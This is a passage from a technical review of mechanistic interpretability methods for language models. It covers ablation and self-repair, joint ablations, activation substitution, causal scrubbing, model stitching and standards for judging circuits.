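| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired all the damage and ended slightly better than before, while the largest repaired only about a third. Most of the repair in the smallest model came from weaker suppression, which isn't redundancy, because a head that subtracts less can't produce the right name by itself. The largest model still had backups, since holding them fixed made the damage 0.30 worse, but they were spread over many heads. In that model, 34 heads were needed to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model. These results come from template sentences for one task, although the same trend appeared in a second model family, OPT.

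Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that no component switches on after an ablation. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions contributed. For 68 of them the contribution followed a straight line:

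contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they contributed more as the main signal weakened. Seven of the ten IOI heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small also followed such a line, all with negative slopes. If a component responded only after a failure, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present.

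This explains why ablation seems to activate dormant components, but it doesn't show that they aren't backups. In the toy network that outputs max(*a*, *b*), the contribution of *b* is 1 − *a* when *b* is 1, so it rises linearly as *a* falls, even though *b* never changes and is a perfect backup. The 81 candidates were also not a random sample, because the researchers picked them for promoting or suppressing words such as "true" and "false".

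The amount of self-repair for a head can also change during fine-tuning. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that it grew steadily for one IOI head as the model was fine-tuned on the task, until an abrupt change.

### Measuring joint effects

The direct way to look for redundancy is to remove several components at once and compute

joint-effect ratio = effect of removing all of them together / sum of the effects of removing each alone

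If two components are backups for each other, removing either does nothing and removing both stops the behaviour, so the ratio of the damage from removing both to the summed damage from removing each alone is far above 1. If their contributions add up, the ratio is 1. If the behaviour needs both, removing either does all the damage, so the ratio is 0.5. Two consecutive steps of one calculation also give 0.5.

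The ratio depends on the metric. For the toy network that outputs the mean of ten parts, the ratio is 1 if the metric is the mean, but far above 1 if the metric is whether the mean exceeds one half.

Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 for the three name movers and eight backups in the IOI circuit. They also proved that measuring single components in the intact network can't always reveal a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and zero ablation effect, and differ only once the main components are removed.

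Gong and colleagues therefore rank each head by how much its ablation effect grows after they remove the name movers. A known backup head ranked above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablations. Removing three other heads instead, which did similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to how much the model's performance drops. The method's main limitation is that researchers must already know the main components.

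Redundancy can involve far more than eleven heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction, the repeated-sequence task for which He and colleagues had found no small sufficient set. Mean-ablating the five heads with the clearest induction behaviour destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the ability, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a whole "community" of heads destroyed 97.1%, while ablating the same number of heads outside it destroyed 2.9%. This is good evidence that the community matters, but the community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so the result hardly localises induction.

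Redundancy also makes circuits less reproducible. When several routes are interchangeable, an automatic search that removes connections one at a time will discard some of them, and tiny differences can decide which ones it keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Circuits from the same model had different connections, but the paper found no reliable evidence that they performed different computations.

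### Joint ablation in a gene-expression model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied these methods to Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Its tokens stand for genes instead of words. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 sufficiently active SAE features in one layer and found nearly 1.4 million effects on features in later layers.

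The joint ablations covered much less. An earlier study had tested 20 pairs of features with related biological functions, and the new one tested eight triples. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Only seven of the triples' 5,000 effects on later features were larger than the sum of the single effects. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, that redundancy increases in larger groups, and that no mechanism needs several features at once.

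The numbers don't support these conclusions if redundancy means having backups. Backups produce ratios above 1, and almost none appeared. Features that are needed together should produce ratios below 1, but Kendiukhov rules out that arrangement. A chain of steps should also produce ratios below 1, and each triple took one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may have acted partly through the later ones. Effects in opposite directions lower the ratio as well, because the formula ignores their signs.

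The fall from 0.74 for pairs to 0.59 for triples is not surprising either. Suppose that each feature alone has an effect of 1 and that the effects overlap like areas on a map. A ratio of 0.74 means that two features together cover 1.48. If every pair overlaps this much, three features must cover between 1.48 and 1.96, which gives a ratio between 0.49 and 0.65. The observed 0.59 is within that range, so the result for triples adds little to the result for pairs.

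The Geneformer experiments show that joint ablation is practical with learned features, but their ratios are weak evidence about language models. Kendiukhov measured effects on features inside the network, while Gong and colleagues measured an effect on the answer and got a ratio on the other side of 1. Kendiukhov also notes that the result needs repeating in other gene-expression models.

### Searching again after removing a circuit

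Another approach is to remove a whole circuit and look for a replacement. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something inanimate, such as "storm". They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred inanimate nouns. They tested GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

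Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components with a gradient-based estimate of their effects. Reproducing 85% of the behaviour took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13% in the other three models. Removing just the top 20 connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, and removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage. The researchers then repeated the search, once without the top 20 connections and once without the entire circuit, and found no strong backup either time.

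The collapse after 20 removals is the better evidence, because a backup that could take over immediately would have prevented it. But a faithfulness of 0 in this study means that the model scores as it would on the paired sentence, which calls for an inanimate noun. A model that had only lost the information would probably score between those two cases. The ablation may therefore have inserted the wrong answer as well as deleting the right one, and a backup would then have had to outweigh that wrong answer.

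The second search could also have missed a backup. When Gong and colleagues tried the same kind of gradient estimate on the intact IOI network, it ranked known backups above other heads only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. Another gradient method, applied after removing the name movers, reached 77%. So searching again after the removal is sensible but far from reliable.

Some of the most important connections also carried the input into the first MLP layer, where the difference between the two kinds of verb was already visible. Cutting them may remove information that every later route needs, including routes that could otherwise replace each other. The study makes a compact backup for the whole behaviour unlikely in these models, but it doesn't rule out backups for the later steps or a backup spread across many connections.

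### What each pattern of effects supports

If removing one component has a large effect, the behaviour depends on it under that ablation. Before concluding that the component carries information about the task, a researcher should check that the effect survives a gentler ablation, such as replacing the component's output with the optimal constant. Even then, the component may be one of many that the behaviour needs. The animacy circuits had a core of 20 connections that were essential to the behaviour, but reproducing it required far more connections.

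If ablating each component alone has little effect but ablating them together has a large one, the components can make up for one another. Ablating a random set of the same size should do much less damage; otherwise, the researcher may simply have broken the network. This pattern is consistent with backup components, but also with many contributions whose sum must pass a threshold. The difference matters for premise 3, that no small set of components carries a distributed feature. The premise is false for this behaviour if a few of the components can sustain it without the others, but it holds for that choice of components if the behaviour always needs most of them.

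If all the measured effects are small, including the joint ones, the network can do without each of the sets that the researcher removed. The behaviour may still depend on a small set that the researcher didn't test, so these results don't show that it is distributed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs but more than nine quadrillion sets of eleven (the number of name movers and backups combined), far too many to test. The case for a distributed computation is stronger if the damage grows gradually as a researcher removes more components, in many different orders, and no small group stands out.

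## What substitution shows that ablation cannot

Many kinds of damage make a network perform worse, so an ablation reveals little about what a component carries. With a substitution, a researcher can predict which new answer the network will give. A network seldom gives one particular wrong answer by accident, so a correct prediction is evidence about what the component carries, not just how much it matters.

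The substitute can come from a similar input, an unrelated prompt, another network or a handwritten program. Roughly, the later the source is in this list, the less the substitute has in common with the activation it replaces, and the harder the test is to pass.

### Predicting the new answer

In an interchange intervention, the substitute for a set of components *S* is *S*(*x*′), its activations on a second input *x*′. If the network follows an algorithm *g* and *S* carries one of the algorithm's variables, *V*, then swapping *S* in the network should give the same result as swapping *V* in the algorithm:

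*f*(*x* | *S* ← *S*(*x*′)) = *g*(*x* | *V* ← *V*(*x*′))

A network that adds three numbers outputs 9 for 2 + 3 + 4 and 12 for 6 + 1 + 5. If *S* carries the sum of the first two numbers, replacing its value in the first run with its value from the second should give 7 + 4 = 11, which is the answer to neither problem. If *S* carries the final answer, the output should be 12, and if *S* carries nothing relevant, it should stay 9. Ablating *S* can't distinguish the first two cases, because removing either the partial sum or the final answer would make the network fail.

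The second input must be one for which the two hypotheses predict different results. With 6 + 1 + 4, both predict 11, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces this kind of analysis to 2020 work on how transformers judge whether one sentence follows from another, in examples with negation. Researchers later extended it to computer vision.

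### The Lion King neurons

In an experiment from Goodfire's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the character who kills Simba's father. When the researchers removed 18 neurons they had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

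This shows that the 18 neurons matter. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, whether other neurons could have the same effect, and whether the effect depends on the question. The experiments use much smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, each with only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. Each intervention acts at the last token of the prompt, and the score is the margin, the logit difference between the right answer and a chosen alternative.

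In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two options in questions about capital cities, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz picked 12 neurons that had large effects when set to zero. They looked important by the usual standards. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The individual effects of the chosen neurons added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the same group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

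But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% or less. The activations hardly varied between questions, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and nothing in the results suggests this signal has to do with Paris. It can't simply favour option A either, because the strongest neuron remained the strongest when Yavuz swapped the options. Perhaps it makes the model more decisive whatever the question.

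The control that revealed this used the same neurons with content from another question. A random control could not have revealed it, because random neurons also lack the constant signal.

### From "Scar" to "Simba" in smaller models

Yavuz's second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then Scar. Yavuz took the substitute activations from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the neurons carry the content of the answer, the substitution should make the model output "Simba".

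Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and kept those that each model could solve with a reasonable margin. For each chain, the 12 neurons were those with the strongest effects under substitution. Some of these effects were measured directly and others were estimated from gradients. An answer "flips" when the model starts to rank the bridge above the right answer.

| Model | Chains tested | Flipped by the 12 neurons | Flipped by 12 random neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Chains where two subsets with no shared neuron each flip it |
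|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 6 neurons, median 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 8, median 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 to 7, median 2 | 7 of 8 |

When Yavuz let the models write out their answers, most of the flipped ones did begin with the bridge. For comparison, Yavuz also chose a separate group of 12 neurons for each chain by the effect of zeroing them. Three of the results for Qwen3-1.7B show how the two interventions can differ:

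| Question | Normal answer | After substitution | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*? | Scar | Simba | Simba |
| In which country was the painter of the *Mona Lisa* born? | Italy | Leonardo da Vinci | France |
| Which ocean borders the country whose capital is Lisbon? | Atlantic Ocean | Portugal | Atlantic Ocean |

Substitution made the model answer with the bridge in all three cases. Zeroing did so in one case, produced an unrelated wrong answer in another and changed nothing in the third. Across the three models, substitution typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, whereas zeroing mainly lowered the right answer's logit.

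Still, "Simba" is a less surprising answer than it seems. The models knew nearly all the single steps but solved only about half of the two-step questions, and when they failed they typically gave the bridge. Damage alone might therefore make a model answer with the bridge, as it did in Qwen3-1.7B when Yavuz zeroed the other group. Activations from a different chain also removed 85 to 92% of the margin in a typical case. The matching activations removed 152 to 189%, and anything above 100% flips the answer. So roughly half of the effect seems to be disruption that any foreign content would cause. The rest depends on the content and pushes the model's answer over to the bridge.

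Additive effects could explain the subsets that share no neurons more simply than redundancy does. The effects accumulated fairly smoothly as Yavuz added neurons, and in nearly every pair the joint effect was close to the sum of the single ones. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 2.5, any three neurons flip the answer, so there are four separate groups that can do it. If the margin is 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Whether separate groups exist can therefore depend on the model's confidence, even when the network's arrangement is the same.

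Yavuz's results are consistent with this. Among chains with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had separate subsets that each flipped the answer, compared with 4 of 13 chains with a larger margin. This analysis is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one model. The pattern may also arise because some kinds of question have both smaller margins and more alternatives. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their effect on the margin, without checking what the models then wrote.

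The groups did carry over to rephrased versions of the same question, and they had little effect on other chains. These experiments didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, which are in a model about 20 times larger than any used here. They do show that removing all 18 and seeing the answer change doesn't settle whether four of them would have been enough.

### What single substitutions cannot reach

Researchers usually substitute one component at a time and assemble the results into a circuit. This assumes that a component's effect stays the same when another component changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows why single substitutions often can't test that assumption.

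Suppose component A feeds component B, and the number *b* that B outputs normally equals *a*, the output of A. On the original prompt both are 0. Consider two hypotheses about the network's output:

output 1 = *a* + *b*
output 2 = *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*)

If a researcher sets *a* to 2, B recomputes and *b* also becomes 2, so the output is 4 under both hypotheses. Setting *b* to 5 instead leaves *a* at 0, and the output is 5 under both. The extra term is zero after any single substitution, so none can distinguish the hypotheses. Setting *a* to 2 and *b* to 5 together gives 7 under one hypothesis and 13 under the other.

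Kadu and colleagues proved how much can hide in this way for idealised connections. It depends on the function that links the two components:

- If the link is linear, products of two quantities can already hide, as in the example.
- If it is a normalisation step, such as the one that rescales the residual stream, only terms of degree five or higher can.
- If it is a softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) or a gate, no polynomial term can.

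For linear links, the problem grows with the number of components. With two components, a cubic polynomial has ten coefficients, and single substitutions fix only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five components, there are 56 coefficients and single substitutions fix only 16 combinations, which leaves 71% undetermined.

In 185 recorded runs of real transformers (GPT-2 small and two Qwen models), every cubic term had some effect on the results of single substitutions, but the effect was often weak. In 171 of those runs, the interaction that the researchers predicted from the link had a mean-square effect more than ten times as large when they changed both components together as when they changed only one. They planned this analysis after inspecting the data.

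The direct remedy is to run the missing combinations. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the output when A has the value *u* and B the value *v*, with 0 standing for each component's normal value on the prompt. Then

*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. In the example, *T* is 0 under the first hypothesis and 10 under the second.

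Kadu and colleagues measured *T* in the IOI circuit, with S-inhibition heads as A and name movers as B. In a typical run, *T* was 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest single value in a run was typically 17%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small *T*. It did not show whether *T* is larger for these heads than for heads with no role in the task, because most values for the latter were too close to numerical noise.

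This supports adding up effects, but the experiment leaves out the most interesting interaction, the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers' attention. The researchers held the name movers' outputs fixed and tested only how the two outputs combine afterwards.

Two other preregistered hypotheses failed. The first was that a circuit found with one type of intervention would lose much of its faithfulness under another type, and vice versa. The circuits from the two types largely overlapped. The second was that translating activations into vocabulary scores would create distinctive blind spots, beyond those of a random projection. The data, from one model and one task, did not meet the criterion. The first failure is mildly reassuring, because single substitutions may identify much the same components even if they leave it unclear how those components combine.

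### Causal scrubbing

If making two substitutions together can reveal more than making them separately, a researcher might use a single run to make every substitution that a hypothesis permits. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method published in 2022, is based on this idea.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the method then does the following:

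1. Replace A's activation with one from a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. Replace B's activation with one from a random input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. Replace C's activation with one from any input at all.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds into A and B, back to the start of the network.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before. Scrubbing tests whether anything apart from the stated content matters, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention tests whether the stated content changes the answer. Suppose A's activation also depended on whether the first number is even, and the network used that information. The random replacements would scramble it, and performance would drop.

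Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers had already worked out an explanation by other means, with one claim about which heads inform the output and two about how those heads get their information. A score of 100% means the scrubbed network does as well as the original, and 0% is the score with randomly shuffled labels. Pairing the first claim with each of the others gave scores of 88% and 84%, and testing all three together gave 72%. Testing all three combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. Each added detail permits more replacements, so there are more chances for the explanation to be wrong.

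The standard account of induction did worse at first. It holds that one head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this record to find what followed the current token last time. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then let the later head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, gave it more information about the current token, and made special provision for three heads that attend to earlier copies of that token. The score rose to 86%, which suggests that the simple circuit was a real part of the mechanism but left out much of it.

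A high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is right. Two features that always occur together in the data permit the same replacements, so the method can't tell them apart. A hypothesis can also score higher by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, because scrambling those heads can make up for performance lost elsewhere.

One of the method's developers later commented that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that its main contribution was negative. The developer thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. The team stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. Another commenter replied that explanations of toy models had held up well, including one for modular arithmetic. They can both be right, and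 this difference between toy and larger models would be expected if larger networks spread a behaviour over more pathways than researchers can list.

### Moving a computation into another prompt

So far the substitutes have come from inputs closely related to the original. A harder test is to take an activation from a prompt that requires one operation, insert it into a prompt that requires another, and see whether the model carries out the first operation. If this works, the component carries something like an instruction that the rest of the network can use in other prompts.

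Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke looked for heads that passed three common tests and then tried to move their activations. Questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B give the clearest example:

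| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessity: zero the five selected heads | The log-probability of the right answer falls by 1.88, compared with at most 0.49 on other kinds of question |
| Decodability: train a simple classifier on the heads' activations | It can tell what kind of task the prompt contains |
| Repair: zero the leading head, then restore its own activation on the prompt's tokens | This undoes 82% of the damage |
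| Transfer: move that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rises by 1.21 |

A control shows that the last result was not a success. When the source and target prompts required the same operation, the log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.34. Even answers in an impossible format became more likely. The head was therefore moving general information about the source prompt.

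Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. Some had no effect on the other prompt, some pushed the answer the wrong way, and the rest did no better than their controls.

Quirke ran two positive controls to check whether the transfer test was too weak to detect anything. The first used a function vector, which is a direction averaged over examples of a task and can make a model perform that task in a new prompt. Adding it to a prompt that left the task unclear raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. The second control was a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the operation had a compact carrier in the residual stream, and changing it switched the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random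 change. The other two runs had no strong carrier, so Quirke couldn't use them to test the method.

These controls show that the method can work on residual-stream directions. It has had no equivalent success on attention heads in a full-sized model with a competing instruction, which is the case that matters. The failures are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if it had succeeded there.

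Quirke's results also have more than one explanation. When a researcher moves one head's activation, the rest of the model is still processing a request to subtract. If the model adds only when several components all signal addition, changing one of them will have no effect, even if that component does carry the operation. The results fit a computation spread over several heads or done in the MLP layers, as well as one in which the heads have no such role.

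In a further experiment, Quirke intervened on a direction in Qwen's residual stream instead of a head. The direction clearly distinguished the inner addition from the inner subtraction in problems such as (*a* + *b*) × *c*, and Quirke added it while the model was answering a problem with the other operation. In 32 attempts each way, the model never gave the answer that the change should have produced. One way, the change barely affected the output, so that half of the result means little. The same experiment with a final addition instead of a multiplication also failed, and the attempt to repeat it in Llama failed before it could test anything.

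The main study is also limited, because Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls for only about eight of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 questions per task. The evidence for distinguishing the four tests is stronger than the evidence for any general claim about heads. A head can be necessary, contain readable information and repair the damage from its own ablation without holding an operation that works elsewhere.

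### Parts from another network

In model stitching, the substitute comes from a different network. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the first part of one language model, translated its residual stream and let a second model finish. The translation is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

*h*(second model) ≈ *h*(first model) × *P* + *c*

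The researchers fitted *P* and *c* to make the translated activations resemble the second model's own, and added a term that encouraged the translations in the two directions to undo each other. They did not train on the quality of the final predictions. The table gives the loss, where lower is better.

| Models, with the loss of each alone | Smaller model first, larger finishes | Larger model first, smaller finishes |
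|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3.60) and 160M (3.14) | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (3.07) and medium (2.77) | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2.52) and 9B (2.36) | 3.28 | 2.73 |

In the best case, the first half of GPT-2 small followed by the second half of GPT-2 medium predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small does. The other five combinations did worse than either of their models alone, but still well enough to show that the translation preserves a lot.

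Stitching tightly constrains only the source of the substitute. It replaces the whole residual stream, so it can't show which components carry a feature. The translation can also mix all the coordinates. Two models could pass the test with the same information in their streams even if they compute it with quite different circuits. The models in each pair also come from the same family.

A more precise version of the experiment transfers a single direction between models. The researchers took directions that make one Gemma model respond in a given language and mapped them into the other Gemma model. For some languages, the mapped direction worked about as well as one found in the second model itself, and for others it hardly worked. Models may therefore share some features in a form that a simple mapping preserves, but researchers have to check each feature separately.

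### Replacing a component with a program

The most demanding substitute doesn't come from a network at all. If a researcher really knows what a component does, it should be possible to write the step as an ordinary program and run it in the component's place. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn this into a formal requirement, which they call component replaceability. It needs two translators. One, α, turns activations into symbols that the program can use, and the other, γ, turns the program's symbols back into activations. For at least a share 1 − ε of inputs,

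network(*x*) = later part(γ(program step(α(earlier part(*x*)))))

The network runs up to the component, the program performs that component's step, and the network runs the rest. Palumbo and colleagues add three more requirements. One tests whether the program's step predicts the component's output, after α converts that output into symbols. The other two apply this prediction test and the substitution test to the whole program up to that point, because small errors in successive steps can add up.

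They applied these tests to a two-layer transformer trained on a logic problem. The model takes ten clauses as input, each containing two of five true-or-false variables or their negations, and decides whether some assignment of values makes at least one part of every clause true. It is right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer collects the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer check the formula against particular assignments. If any of these neurons fires, the model answers "satisfiable".

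There are two programs for the 34 neurons. The simple program gives each neuron a list of assignments, and the neuron fires if any of them satisfies the formula. The complex program gives each neuron a decision tree instead, because some neurons become less active when certain assignments satisfy the formula. The table gives upper limits on the error rates.

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
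|---|---|---|
| Program is wrong about at least one of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the step changes the model's final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The program that describes the neurons less accurately does better as a replacement. One likely reason is that the final answer needs only one active neuron, so mistakes about the others don't matter. The simple lists are also built so that they never fire on an unsatisfiable formula. Since the model is right 99.76% of the time, any program that solved the logic problem perfectly would disagree with it on 0.24% of formulas. An error rate of 0.29% is close to that, so the replacement test may mostly measure whether the program solves the problem.

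The success of the replacement also depends partly on the translator γ. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active above 0.5, but they had to insert a value of 2 for the replacement to be reliable. Without this higher value, the lists changed up to 13.5% of the answers and the trees up to 24.9%.

Even the strictest kind of substitution therefore tests whether a program can do a component's job, not whether the component does it the same way. The simple lists are often wrong about which neurons are active, so they would often give wrong predictions about the effect of ablating particular neurons.

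## When a set of components counts as the explanation

Suppose a researcher has found a set of components whose ablation or substitution changes a behaviour in the expected way. The set may still be a poor explanation of that behaviour. It could leave out half of the mechanism, include parts that do nothing, or be one of a thousand sets that would have done equally well. Researchers have proposed at least six standards for a circuit:

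| Standard | Requirement | Common test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone behaves like the full network | Ablate everything outside the circuit |
| Completeness | The circuit includes everything the network uses for the behaviour | Ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour stops |
| Minimality | No part of the circuit is superfluous | Remove the parts one at a time |
| Consistency | The same parts matter on different inputs | Find a circuit for each input and compare them |
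| Specificity | The circuit matters more for its own task than for others | Ablate it and test the network on other tasks |
| Uniqueness | No different circuit does as well | Repeat the search, or list every circuit |

The toy network that outputs max(*a*, *b*) shows that these standards can conflict. The circuit {*a*} is faithful, because removing *b* doesn't change the output, and it is minimal. But it isn't complete, because *b* still produces the output when *a* is removed, and it isn't unique, because {*b*} is equally faithful and minimal. The circuit {*a*, *b*} is complete but not minimal. No circuit in this network is faithful, complete and minimal at once, so a circuit can fail a test even if the researcher made no mistake.

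In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues wrote statistical tests for several of these standards and applied them to six published circuits. Makou and colleagues cite that work as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity, which correspond roughly to faithfulness and completeness.

### Faithfulness depends on what replaces the rest

A faithfulness score depends on what counts as "outside the circuit". If the circuit is a list of connections, a researcher can keep only those connections, or keep every outgoing connection from the components where they start. Makou and colleagues compared these methods on the connections that their search had found for both common and rare words. Keeping the extra connections raised copying accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 in the largest. Makou and colleagues say most studies use this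 more lenient method, so unlisted connections may account for much of the score of some published circuits.

The score also depends on the values that replace everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the higher score. They scored each circuit by how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. Then they measured how often it gave the full model's answer (or, in one task, a valid answer) on 100 new prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

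The researchers compared circuits found by automatic search methods for four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI. With resampling, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. In these pairs, it did worse by an average of only 0.9 to 2 percentage points, or one or two prompts in 100. The test on new prompts also used resampling, so "worse" here means worse by another measure of faithfulness.

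The choice of ablation made a larger difference. In the Greater-Than task, a model completes a year so that it comes after an earlier one. The researchers made alternative circuits for this task by swapping some connections of a published circuit for others. Scores based on resampling misranked 4.4% of the circuit pairs, while scores based on zero ablation misranked 53.4%, no better than chance. Under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher score did 26 points worse on average.

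Geng and colleagues think this happens because the circuit's components receive unfamiliar inputs, so the score partly measures how well they work with the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and in 96 pairs at least one gave the better circuit the higher score, including on prompts not used to find that restoration. Some restorations put back most of the signals, but in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replacement values contributed to the wrong rankings.

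### Completeness and the model's mistakes

The usual test of a circuit's completeness is to ablate its connections, keep all the others, and check whether the behaviour stops. A circuit can pass this test just by containing one step that every route depends on. Ablating the word embeddings would stop any behaviour, for example, but nobody would call the embeddings a complete explanation. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found pass the test, but they could do so without being complete. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six.

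In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without explaining any of the model's errors.

The real circuits behaved similarly. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit from 2022 and three circuits found by automatic searches agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors.

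This may be partly because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues compared the errors with correct answers that were equally close, and in some tasks the difference disappeared. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, for example, one Llama 3.1 circuit agreed with 80% of the model's correct answers overall, 46.7% of the close correct answers, and 54.9% of the errors. In IOI, a difference remained for every circuit.

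Rarity alone does not explain why the search misses the errors. On the same set of science questions, Gemma 2's errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, but one circuit reproduced only 54.4% of the errors, compared with 80.3% of the correct answers. Giving errors half of the total weight in an IOI search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91%.

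Adding heads to the 2022 circuit worked better. The researchers searched for additions that would reproduce the errors, with each addition being one head at one kind of token position. With 63 additions, agreement on errors in a fresh test set rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, agreement on errors reached 17 to 41%.

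Some of the errors depended on the object in the sentence, which plays no part in the 2022 account. In a sentence with "gave a bone to", for example, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Substitutions like this corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced. When the researchers held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. So the object can change the signal that normally turns attention away from the repeated name.

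Whether this makes the 2022 circuit incomplete depends on what it is supposed to explain. It can be a good account of how GPT-2 small usually gets IOI right. As an account of which name the model will choose, it leaves out causes that decide some of the hard cases, and a researcher diagnosing failures needs those causes most. Including them makes the circuit more than three times as large, counting each head once for each kind of position.

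### Minimality and spare room

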